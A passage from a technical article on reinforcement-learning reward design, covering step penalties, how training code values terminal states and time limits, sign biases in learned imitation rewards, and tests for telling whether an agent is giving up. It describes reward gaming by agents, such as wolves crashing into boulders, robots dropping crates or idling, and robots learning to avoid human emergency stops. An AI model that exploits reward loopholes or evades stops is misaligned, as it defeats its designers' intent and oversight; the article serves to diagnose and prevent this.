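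Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent whose initial estimates include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives potential-based shaping. Removing a step penalty of c and adding c/(1 − γ) to every initial estimate therefore has the same effect as keeping the penalty and subtracting c/(1 − γ) from the reward at every ending. Either way, the agent explores without an incentive to forfeit.

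In Matignon and colleagues' 20-by-20 maze, agents with raised initial estimates found the goal sooner, but for a while afterwards they took more steps to reach it because they kept exploring. Initial estimates are also hard to control in a neural network. A constant potential avoids this problem, although Müller and Kudenko warn that a large penalty at every ending can steer early exploration away from the goal as well as from failures.

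### Minimum-time rewards on robots

The best recent evidence in favour of step penalties comes from Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target under three rewards:

- A guiding reward, equal to minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it.
- A contact reward of 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
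- A minimum-time reward of −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped.

Episodes lasted 1,000 steps under the first two rewards and ended at the target under the third. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward. Those with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and less evenly, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer. On two real robot arms, policies trained with the minimum-time reward were marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward.

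This is good evidence that a step penalty can produce fast policies when there is no way to lose, but weaker evidence for preferring one to the alternatives. All three rewards favour an early arrival, and only the minimum-time version required the arm to stop at the target, which may account for some of the difference. Vasan and colleagues also mention a single discounted reward for success, but didn't include it in their comparison.

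They also trained four real robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward, using 60,000 to 160,000 steps each, and all four learned. As a rule of thumb, they looked for at least 10 successes in 20,000 steps from the untrained policy. For one arm, a limit of 3 or 6 seconds per attempt gave about 13 successes, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. So learning with a step penalty still requires a starting policy that occasionally succeeds.

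Another possible repair is to continue the episode after a failed attempt, as they do with the arm. When it runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position and subtract a penalty for the steps this takes. The penalties continue after a failure, so failing doesn't reduce their total. An arm that times out three times at 100 steps, with 20 steps for each reset, and then succeeds in 25 has a return of −385.

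The rover's designer could do the same by having a crane lift it out of the ravine and back to the start. The rover might still gain from a reset, though, because the gate might be open next time. Suppose the gate is open half the time and the crane takes 10 steps. From a closed gate, driving into the ravine until the gate opens has an expected return of −1.2, compared with −2 for the long route. If the crane takes 20 steps, the ravine's expected return falls to −2.2 and the long route is better. Choosing the ravine when it has the higher return is a sensible use of time, as long as the penalty matches the time a reset really takes.

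More recently, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning, an algorithm that solves long goal-reaching tasks with no external reward. They found that its learned representations act as an implicit reward, which encourages the agent to explore until it reaches the goal and then to exploit what it has learned.

### Choosing between the options

For a game with a maximum length and clear wins and losses, a time penalty applied only to wins is probably the best default, because it needs little calculation and gives the agent no incentive to lose quickly, even early in training. If the agent rarely wins at first and needs feedback at every step, a step penalty that also deducts for unused time after a loss ranks outcomes the same way. Discounting alone is enough if the γ that the algorithm already uses makes the agent win fast enough.

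| Option | Rewards speed? | Can it reward forfeiting? | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty alone | Yes | Yes, above the break-even penalty | Chance of winning and steps left, in every situation that matters |
| No time incentive | No | No | Nothing |
| Discounting alone | Yes, and it also rewards delaying a loss | No | A γ that suits the length of the task |
| Success-only time charge | Yes | Only if the charge can exceed W + L | The maximum length, and which endings are successes |
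| Potential-based shaping | No, apart from any discounting | No, if terminal potentials are zero | A useful potential, and every terminal state |
| Step penalty with a final charge at every ending | No, apart from any discounting | No | γ or the maximum length, and every terminal state |
| Step penalty with a final charge on losses only | Yes | No | γ or the maximum length, and every losing ending |
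| Step penalty that continues after a failure and reset | Yes | Only if a fresh start is worth more than the reset costs | The real cost of a reset |

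## Terminal states, time limits and learned rewards in training code

Even without a step penalty, an agent can have a reason to end its episodes early if its reward is usually negative and the training code counts all reward after the end as zero. If the reward is usually positive, the same code gives the agent a reason to prolong them. This is easy to miss when the reward is learned from data, because nobody chose its sign.

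### Why zero isn't neutral

A bootstrapping algorithm moves its estimate for the current state towards a target of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and V(s′) is the estimate for the next state. On a step that ends the episode, the target is just r. *ReBound* (2026), on training cars to drive fast, combines the two cases with a flag that removes the γV(s′) term when it equals 1, which happens after a collision.

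Suppose a car receives −0.5 at every step, γ is 0.99 and there is no penalty for crashing. The code gives a crash a future value of zero, so the target for a crash is just that step's reward, −0.5. Driving on forever is worth −50, so crashing is much better. If the reward is +0.5 instead, the target for a crash is 0.5 and driving on is worth 50, so crashing is much worse. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) points out that zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero, which they seldom do.

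### Rewards learned from an expert

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network called a discriminator. For each state and action, it estimates the probability D that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, usually by one of two formulas:

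positive reward: −log(1 − D)

negative reward: log D

Both formulas favour actions that look like the expert's, but the first can never be negative and the second can never be positive.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use a task with three states to show what goes wrong. The expert moves from the start to a middle state and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second run goes from the middle back to the start once before it finishes. If the agent behaves like the second run, a fully trained discriminator gives these values:

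| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping run's moves | D | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

At γ = 0.99, the expert's run returns 1.78 and the looping run 2.44. The agent earns nothing for going back, but it then earns the first reward again. The expert's run has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than most designers would choose. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms.)

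The negative reward has the opposite effect. It works like a step penalty, and Kostrikov and colleagues warn that it fails in tasks where the agent is supposed to survive.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a related method, uses a third formula, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. An untrained agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so D starts out low and the reward starts out negative. At D = 0.1 the reward is about −2.2 per step, which adds up to about −220 over an endless episode at γ = 0.99, while ending the episode is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly end episodes early at this stage of training instead of trying to imitate the expert.

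Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. They mark this final state with an added input that is 1 after the end and 0 before it, and include the state in both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The discriminator then scores it like any other state, and the agent keeps receiving its reward forever. Suppose the agent imitates the expert so well that D is 0.5 everywhere. Under the positive formula, every step before and after the end earns 0.69, so the discounted total is about 69 no matter when the episode ends. They found that computing the final state's value from a formula was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it.

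One test of the problem used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent failed completely without the remedy but learned quickly with it.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. The discriminator output 0.5 for everything, so the robot got a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. A decent score on a task like this is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

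The same issue arises in robot manipulation. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that positive learned rewards encourage an agent to "stay alive" and never complete its task. It describes a simpler fix, which is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward to make them all negative. This suits tasks that end only in success. If dropping an object also ended the episode, the shift could give the agent an incentive to drop it.

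Rewards learned from people's preferences have no natural sign. If a person prefers one flight to another, adding the same constant to both flights' scores explains the choice equally well. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) therefore choose the sign to suit the task. They make all rewards negative for a simulated aircraft landing, where the end of an episode generally means success.

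### A quick test for the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into two tests for code that learns from human data. The agent can move between two states for up to 10 steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns 1, so the agent should stay for all 10 steps. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so the agent should leave as soon as it can, after two steps.

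They ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A designer therefore can't tell from the name GAIL whether an agent will learn to stop or to keep going.

An implementation of preference learning failed in a different way, with results that ranged from random to perfect. It compared stretches of equal length and ignored whether they would end the episode. Because every step in the task earned the same reward, all the stretches looked equally good. The learned reward therefore stayed at its random starting values, which determined whether the agent stayed in the episode or left it.

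The tests are small enough to run before any large training run. If only one of them gives a good result, there is reason to suspect the code.

### When the agent can end the episode wrongly

Episodes in the EarlyTerm tasks can end in only one way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compares learned rewards in MiniGrid tasks, some of which can also end in failure. In Empty, the agent has to reach a goal square. In DoorKey, it has to fetch a key and unlock a door first. Both tasks end only when the agent reaches the goal or the time limit runs out. GoToDoor has four doors of different colours. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success.

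They trained three agents for each reward and tested each agent on 20 episodes. The "neutral" reward is AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D).

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Negative, with an untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% |

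Episodes always ran to the time limit with the positive reward, while with the negative reward the agent succeeded every time in the first two tasks. In Empty, it did so even with an untrained discriminator, which gave it a reward of −0.69 at every step. That reward is an ordinary step penalty with no added penalty for losing, which is enough when only success can end an episode before the time limit.

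In GoToDoor, the same constant penalty made the agent open the nearest door. Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 25% in their text, which is the chance that the nearest door is red, but 38% in their table.

Training the discriminator mostly fixed this. In GoToDoor, the negative reward still produced shorter episodes than the neutral one and a slightly lower success rate (93% against 97%), which Jena and colleagues take as confirming a bias towards ending early. But that difference is only about four failures against two in 60 episodes. The gaps were larger in two other tasks with wrong endings, at 83% against 91% and 85% against 97%. With only three agents per reward, one bad training run could explain much of these differences.

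The discriminator probably helps because it penalizes opening the wrong door. Suppose the red door is ten steps away, a wrong door is two steps away, and each expert-like step has D = 0.5. Walking to the red door then returns −6.9. If D is 0.001 for opening the wrong door, that route returns −7.6, so the agent should continue to the red door. If D is 0.01, it returns −5.3, so the agent should open the wrong door. The negative reward therefore works better when the discriminator gives bad endings a lower D.

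Learning a reward for the state after an episode ends did badly in GoToDoor, with a success rate close to chance. Jena and colleagues argue that the method can't distinguish one ending from another, because every ending leads to the same final state. They used their own version of the method with a different type of learning algorithm, so this isn't a direct test of the original. A designer who can label the endings could try a separate final state for each kind.

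Jena and colleagues also give an argument for the neutral reward. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives 1 for each expert action and −1 for any other, and the expert needs ten steps. Without discounting, the expert's run returns 10, and a run that copies nine of the expert's actions and ends with a wrong one returns 8. Looping doesn't raise the return, because each wrong step cancels a right one.

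This argument applies to an agent that can already copy the expert. A beginner that gets only three steps in ten right has a return of −4 if it plays on, but 0 if it gets the first step right and opens a wrong door on the second. This fits Kostrikov and colleagues' observation that agents with this reward often finish early at the beginning of training.

### Time limits are not endings

Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, has separate signals for real endings, called *termination*, and time limits, called *truncation*. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that after truncation, the algorithm should use its value estimate for the last state instead of zero. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate the two signals.

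Suppose a robot gets −1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the time limit stops it on a square with an estimated value of −20. The target for its last step is

treated as a terminal state: −1

treated as a time limit: −1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −20.8

The first target is what the robot would get for stepping through the exit. If one in ten visits to the previous square hits the time limit, the average target there is −18.8 instead of −20.8. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier squares.

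With a step penalty, the mistake can also make doing nothing worthwhile. For example, suppose the warehouse robot has c = 0.01, a penalty of L = 3 for dropping the crate and γ = 0.999. It needs exactly 200 steps to carry the crate, and the time limit is 220 steps.

| Option | Limit treated as a terminal state | Limit treated as a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the crate | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Drop it within 5 steps | −3.03 | −3.03 |
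| Stand still | −1.98 | −10 |

The robot should stand still until the episode ends if the code treats the time limit as a terminal state. If the code instead bootstraps at the limit, the discounted penalties for standing still add up to c/(1 − γ), so the robot should carry the crate.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues bootstrap at the end of the run if the time limit is only a convenience for training. If the limit is part of the task, they treat it as a real ending but let the agent observe the time remaining. Without that information, the same state would sometimes lead to an ending and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could see.

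One of their tests is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and episodes last three steps. They trained three agents:

- The standard agent, which treated the limit as an ending and couldn't see the clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there.
- The agent that could see the clock headed for the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still, which is the best policy for a three-step game.
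- The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the game has no limit.

The difference can be large in practice. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with bootstrapping it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead gave it a fixed time limit and let it observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gains distance within the limit but is a poor way to walk.

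They also repeated an earlier experiment on a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, in which the agent learned from a store of past experience. When the code treated the limit as an ending, a larger store made learning much worse. When the code bootstrapped at the limit instead, learning was much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

The same care applies to other outside interruptions of a run. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robots that learn from a human expert who can press an emergency stop. Marking a stop as a terminal state made the robot avoid stops above all else, even with no penalty attached, and its success rate collapsed. The paper explains that a robot can't collect any more reward once the episode has ended. The paper therefore treats a stop as truncation and continues to bootstrap. If the robot's rewards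 had been negative, marking stops as terminal would presumably have encouraged it to get itself stopped.

Some deadlines are terminal states rather than truncations. In the earlier example, the rover's flat battery is a real loss, so the code should treat it as terminal. The rover's observations also include its battery level.

### Making endings look worse on purpose

Kobayashi proposes that the code always underestimate the value after termination, whatever the reward, because designers may not notice whether their rewards are positive or negative. He argues that an agent that underestimates a good ending will waste some time exploring, but one that overestimates a failure may never learn the task.

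In place of r, the target at an ending becomes

r + γV′ − U

where V′ is the network's own estimate for the final state, and U is a deduction that is never negative. Apart from small factors of γ, U is a fixed fraction of two gaps added together. One is between V′ and V, the estimate for the state just before the end. The other is between V and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. At γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's default setting, the fraction is about 0.12. Both gaps are small if the agent was in a steady state when the episode ended, so the deduction is small too.

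Suppose a robot falls with r = −1 and V = V′ = −20. The usual target is −1, and using the network's estimate without a deduction gives −20.8. The second gap is 80, which makes the deduction about 9.9. Kobayashi's target is about −30.7, so falling looks worse than carrying on.

He tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to balance upright. The original reward is positive, at most 10 per step, and he made a negative version by subtracting 10. He trained 12 agents in each condition with modified versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. The average scores, on the original scale, were:

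| Value after the end | PPO, positive | PPO, negative | SAC, positive | SAC, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Network's estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Estimate minus U | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With the usual code, which assigns zero value after an episode ends, subtracting 10 from each reward reduced the score by more than 99%. Kobayashi says that the offset shouldn't change the best policy in theory, but here it does, as in the quiz that ends at the first wrong answer. A pendulum that balances for 1,000 steps and scores 9,357 under the original reward gets −643 after the subtraction, while one that falls after four steps and scores 36 gets −4. The agents trained with the usual code had therefore found a much better policy for the reward they were given.

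The same thing happened on a real robot, a chain of five joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. When the network's own estimate was used instead, the robot kept failing and didn't learn to limit the current. Only Kobayashi's method produced the swing. The experiment was small, with three trials of each method, but it shows a physical robot learning to lose quickly without an explicit step penalty.

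On four harder simulated tasks, SAC did slightly better with the network's plain estimate than with the deduction. The double pendulum results varied widely between agents. Kobayashi describes the formula as heuristic and says it can cause too much or too little exploration. His simulations treated time limits as endings, which may have distorted some results, and he stopped doing this for the real robot.

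The method also penalizes good endings along with bad ones. A designer who knows which endings are losses can avoid this by applying the penalty for unused time only to losses.

The right correction can instead be to raise the value of a terminal state. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats that value as a setting to tune. In its example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for moving from one state to another, where it can either go back for a reward of γ or finish for a reward of −1. Looping forever has a discounted return of −1, while finishing has −1 − γ, so the agent never finishes. Without discounting, finishing is better because it totals −2, while each loop has a small net loss and the total falls without limit. Raising the terminal value from zero to anything above 1/γ makes the agent finish.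 In a game that the agent can lose, raising the terminal value for losses too would make losing more attractive.

An agent can overrate actions that lead to failure even without a reward function. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach goals by learning which future states tend to follow each state and action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds that this method overestimates actions that may end in failure, because the futures cut off by the failure are missing from the data. If half the runs from a ledge end in a fall and the rest reach the goal, the algorithm learns mainly from the successful runs. The proposed correction lowers the estimate according to how much of the future is missing, and it improved survival and success in navigation and walking tasks. The correction still counts a run that reaches the time limit without a failure as having survived, even if the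 agent was about to fall.

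## Telling whether an agent is giving up, and why

When an agent keeps failing, the reward may make failure worthwhile, or the agent may be bad at the task. The two problems need different remedies. A designer can start to tell them apart before training with a few simple calculations.

### Checking the returns before training

The designer works out the return of a successful run, a failed attempt and an idle run, in which the agent does nothing until the time limit. With a step penalty, the agent's quickest possible failure is also worth including.

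Let S be the return of a success, F the return of a failed attempt, and Q the return of not trying, whether by idling or by failing at once. An agent that succeeds with probability p can expect pS + (1 − p)F if it tries. This equals Q at the *indifference point*

p = (Q − F) / (S − F)

Trying is better when the chance of success is above that value. It is always better if the formula gives a number below 0, and never better if the number is above 1.

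For the warehouse robot with 200-step runs and c = 0.01, a delivery returns −1, a drop at the end of the run returns −3 and an immediate drop returns −1.05. The indifference point is therefore a success rate of 1.95/2, or 97.5%. At c = 0.005 it is about 49%. These percentages are easier to judge than the penalties, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time clearly shouldn't drop its crate immediately, yet at c = 0.01 it gets a higher expected return by doing so.

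Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and under seven of those nine, the car that crashed got the higher return.

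One of the seven comes from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, who trained cars in a city simulator. A car earns up to 1 per step for driving at the right speed, with ten steps per second, and loses 1 for a crash. For a one-kilometre trip at 30 km/h, Knox and colleagues calculate these returns:

| Run | Return |
|---|---|
| Success | 1,200 |
| Crash halfway | 599 |
| Standing still | 25 |

(The parked car gets 0.25 per step for the ten seconds they assume it can stand still before the episode ends.)

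A car that is certain to crash halfway therefore still earns more reward by setting out than by staying parked. This happens because the crash penalty is too small, not because of a step penalty. Each step of good driving earns a positive reward, so the car does best to delay the crash for as long as it can. The crash penalty would have to be 575 instead of 1 for crashing halfway to earn the same reward as staying parked. To keep the car parked unless it had a 99% chance of arriving, the penalty would have to be 116,900.

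The reward Isele and colleagues used for crossing road junctions does have a step penalty. The car gets −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, a success returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1 and standing still until time runs out returns −1. Crossing and standing still have the same expected return when the chance of a safe crossing is 9.1/10.9, or about 83%, so the car should cross if its chance is higher than that.

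A crash on the very first step would return about −10.01. Crossing returns more than that if the car has even a 1% chance of success, so the step penalty gives the car hardly any reason to crash on purpose. The car is choosing between crossing and waiting, and that choice depends on the time limit. At junctions with a blocked view, the limit is 60 seconds, so waiting returns −3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the chance of success at which the car is indifferent between crossing and waiting drops to 65%, so the car should take bigger risks where it can see less.

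Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because they are judging the task itself. If a learning algorithm discounts with γ = 0.99 per step, the 83% becomes 87%.

They also converted the indifference points into distances driven per collision, which comes to 0.11 km for the junction reward. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this hardly matters.)

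The idle run, in which the agent does nothing until the time limit, is easy to forget. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians receive penalties for the energy they use, and standing still uses energy too. Walking to the goal at the best speed uses less energy than standing until the time limit only if the limit is more than twice as long as the walk. A pedestrian with a ten-second walk and a 15-second limit therefore gets a smaller penalty by standing still. A longer limit would fix this but slow down training, so the paper proposes an extra penalty for any pedestrian that hasn't reached its goal by the end.

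### Signs in the training log

An agent's average return can rise as it learns to forfeit. Suppose the warehouse robot, at c = 0.01, switches from trying to deliver every crate to dropping each one immediately. Its average return rises from −1.8 to −1.05, but its delivery rate falls from 60% to zero and its episodes shrink from 200 steps to 5. A rising return with a falling win rate is the main warning sign, so the designer should plot the two separately.

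A fall in episode length is harder to interpret, because the designer added the step penalty to get shorter episodes. It helps to record the lengths of wins and losses separately.

| Measure | Agent is getting faster | Agent is giving up | Agent is failing by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Rises | Rises | Stays low or rises slowly |
| Win rate | Holds steady or rises | Falls | Stays low or rises slowly |
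| Length of wins | Falls | Changes little | Varies |
| Length of losses | Changes little | Falls | Varies |
| Last moves before a loss | Tries to avoid it | Heads for it or stops trying | Tries to avoid it |

These averages can miss an agent that gives up only occasionally. At c = 0.005, the warehouse robot should normally carry its crate but let go after a bad slip, when its chance of delivering has fallen to 20%. If it slips in one run in ten, letting go each time lowers its delivery rate by only two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

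Agents that give up and agents that try hard both fail mostly from bad positions, so where an agent fails proves little by itself. The time between the slip and the end of the run is better evidence. After a slip, the run lasts about 150 more steps if the robot is still trying and about 5 if it has given up.

### Two causes

There are two main explanations for an agent giving up. Forfeiting may be the best policy under the reward, as dying is for Martin and colleagues' ideal agent AIμ when all its rewards are negative. Or trying may bring a higher return, but the agent hasn't learned this yet.

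Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up, shows how hard it can be to learn to win. An agent has to place bombs to win, but an untrained agent often fails to get clear of its own. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that must survive eight bombs before it can engage its opponents. If each bomb kills it with probability 0.4, it dies before reaching them about 98% of the time. Even at 0.16, the paper's best case, it dies about 75% of the time. An agent that survives all eight still gets no reward until all its opponents are dead, so an untrained agent gets plenty of evidence that bombs are dangerous but almost none that they are useful.

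Some designers might keep the penalty for a crash low because of a similar problem. If the penalty is high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it is better not to set out, and then never move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a better policy, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. The walking robot's designer held back the step penalty for the same reason.

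### The wolf and the boulder

In 2021, a simple game between wolves and sheep went viral in China. A wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a boulder, and lost 0.1 points for every second it took, according to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter summary of a Chinese news article.

The designers first trained the wolves for 20,000 iterations and found that they were getting worse at catching sheep. The wolves had learned to run into a boulder and die, because this lost fewer points than chasing sheep without catching any. Many people on Chinese social media saw their own burnout in the wolves. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolves eventually learned to catch the sheep.

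Suppose a chase takes 20 seconds, for a total step penalty of 2 points. If the wolf catches the sheep with probability p, its expected score is 10p − 2 for chasing and −1 for crashing immediately, so chasing is better when p is above 10%.

| Chance of a catch | Return from chasing | Return from an immediate crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −1 |
| 5% | −1.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 30% | 1 | −1 |
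| 80% | 6 | −1 |

A wolf that catches one sheep in twenty is better off crashing, but one that catches three in ten should chase. A wolf gets no practice at chasing while it is crashing, so it will only get past the 10% catch rate at which chasing becomes the better choice if its algorithm keeps trying other actions now and then.

Since the wolves did learn to catch sheep, apparently under the same reward, forfeiting wasn't the best policy and the second cause fits. But ChinAI gives no catch rates or chase times, and doesn't make clear whether the designers changed anything else between the runs. A smaller time penalty might also have kept the wolves from forfeiting before they learned to hunt. At 0.02 per second, a wolf would lose 0.4 points in a failed 20-second chase, less than in a crash, so even a wolf that couldn't catch sheep would have had a reason to practise.

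### How ending episodes early can trap a learner

Many designers end an episode as soon as the agent's state is hopeless, such as when a walking robot has lost its balance. This usually speeds up training a lot. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can also create a *false optimum*, a policy that is better than all those close to it but not the best overall. A learner that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck there.

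In one example, the agent has to balance a pendulum upright. Its penalty at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the turning force it applies. That force is always θ times the angle, so the agent has only one number to learn. The force pushes the pendulum back towards upright if θ is negative and further over if θ is positive. The best value of θ is about −0.1.

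If episodes always run to the end, a false optimum already exists near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the agent makes no effort. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated person who lies on the ground because moving takes too much effort. Ending the episode when the pendulum tips more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) can remove this false optimum, because the pendulum never reaches the hanging position.

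But ending the episode also stops the costs. This creates a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the agent knocks the pendulum over to end the episode. According to the paper's equations, a pendulum that starts 1 radian from upright passes the limit on its 17th step.

Adding a penalty to the last step, or a bonus to every step before it, reduces the incentive to lose quickly. So does converting the costs into rewards that are never negative. Hämäläinen and colleagues favour this conversion as a default because the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty or bonus, although it slowed learning in their pendulum test. The conversion suits balancing, but not tasks that the agent should finish.

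The pendulum is a very simple case, and the only one in which the new false optimum is demonstrated. On a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when anything other than a foot touched the ground removed false optima. Still, the pendulum shows that more training won't necessarily stop an agent from giving up, even when its reward favours trying. The wolves stopped crashing into the boulder, but an agent that only makes small changes to θ would stay at 0.5.

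### Tests that tell the causes apart

In the most informative test, which needs no training, the designer writes a simple script that plays sensibly, runs it under the same reward and compares its return with the agent's. For the wolf, the script could steer toward the nearest sheep and around boulders. If the wolf catches a sheep in 40% of these chases and a chase takes 20 seconds on average, the script's average return is 4 − 2 = 2. That is well above −1, so forfeiting can't be the best policy. A hundred chases are enough, because the average return would then have a standard error of about 0.5.

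If the chases take 60 seconds instead, the script's return is −2, which is worse than crashing immediately. This is weaker evidence, because a better script might still beat crashing. The designer can also replace the script with a version of the agent saved before its win rate fell, or with an agent trained without the penalty. Old logs from these agents may be enough, since the designer can recalculate the rewards with a different penalty without new runs.

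If the agent gives up only in bad positions, the script should start from those positions. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for any suspected loophole. They take a recorded run, change it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and see which version has the higher return.

Starting the agent near the goal tests whether it can learn the task. A wolf placed five seconds from a sheep risks only 0.5 points by chasing it, so it should chase even if it never catches anything. If it still heads for a boulder after training, the code or the observations may be wrong. Once it catches nearby sheep reliably, the designer can move the start back in stages. If the wolf still catches sheep from the original distance, it had only lacked practice. If it starts crashing at a distance where it used to catch most of the sheep, the penalty may be too high for chases of that length.

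Another test is to train several agents at each of several penalties, including zero. For a 20-second chase to score as well as crashing immediately, the wolf needs a catch rate of 0% at 0.05 points per second, 10% at 0.1, 30% at 0.2 and 90% at 0.5. If wolves crash just as often with no penalty, the penalty isn't the reason. Freire and colleagues' EarlyTerm tasks can then be used to check for a bias in how the code treats terminal states.

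If the crashes stop at a lower penalty, the penalty contributes to them, but either cause is still possible because a lower penalty helps both beginners and experts. To tell which cause is at work, the designer can train an agent without the penalty until it is skilled, then continue training with the full penalty. If the agent keeps winning and gets a higher return than it would by forfeiting, only beginners have a reason to forfeit. If it starts to forfeit and its return rises, forfeiting gets a higher return than anything else it has learned to do. If some agents trained with the same penalty win while others forfeit, and the winners have the higher return, the others are stuck with a worse policy.

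Training for longer is the easiest test, but its result is the hardest to interpret. If the agent starts to win, as the wolves did, it needed more training. If it doesn't, either cause is possible. For example, a wolf that now chases in only one episode in a hundred and catches 5% of the sheep it chases will catch one sheep in 2,000 episodes on average. Catches may become even rarer, because many algorithms explore less as training goes on.

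Longer training can also reveal forfeiting that did not appear in short runs. In Knox and colleagues' survey, all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved well. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train for longer with the final reward than they did while adjusting it. If forfeiting is the best policy under that reward, the agent may discover it only during this longer training.

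| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A script or an earlier agent gets a higher return than forfeiting | The agent hasn't learned that trying pays | Keep the reward, start episodes nearer the goal or add the penalty later |
| No script or trained agent gets a higher return than forfeiting | Forfeiting is probably the best policy | Lower c, or use a success-only time charge |
| The agent forfeits only in bad positions, and a script does no better there | Forfeiting is probably the best policy in those positions | Accept it if games are interchangeable and restarts are quick, otherwise lower c or add a final charge on losses |
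| A skilled agent keeps winning after the penalty comes on | The penalty is too high only for beginners | Phase the penalty in |
| Some agents forfeit and others win with a higher return | Some agents are stuck at a false optimum | Explore more, or start from a policy that sometimes wins |
| Longer training brings wins | The agent needed more practice | Train for longer, or lower c early on to save time |
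| Failures continue with no penalty | Clumsiness, another negative reward or an error in the code | Check how the code treats terminal states and time limits, then work on the agent's skill |
| The agent idles until the time limit | Idling has a higher return than trying | Lower c, or penalise running out of time if it counts as a failure |

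## Charging language models for tokens and turns

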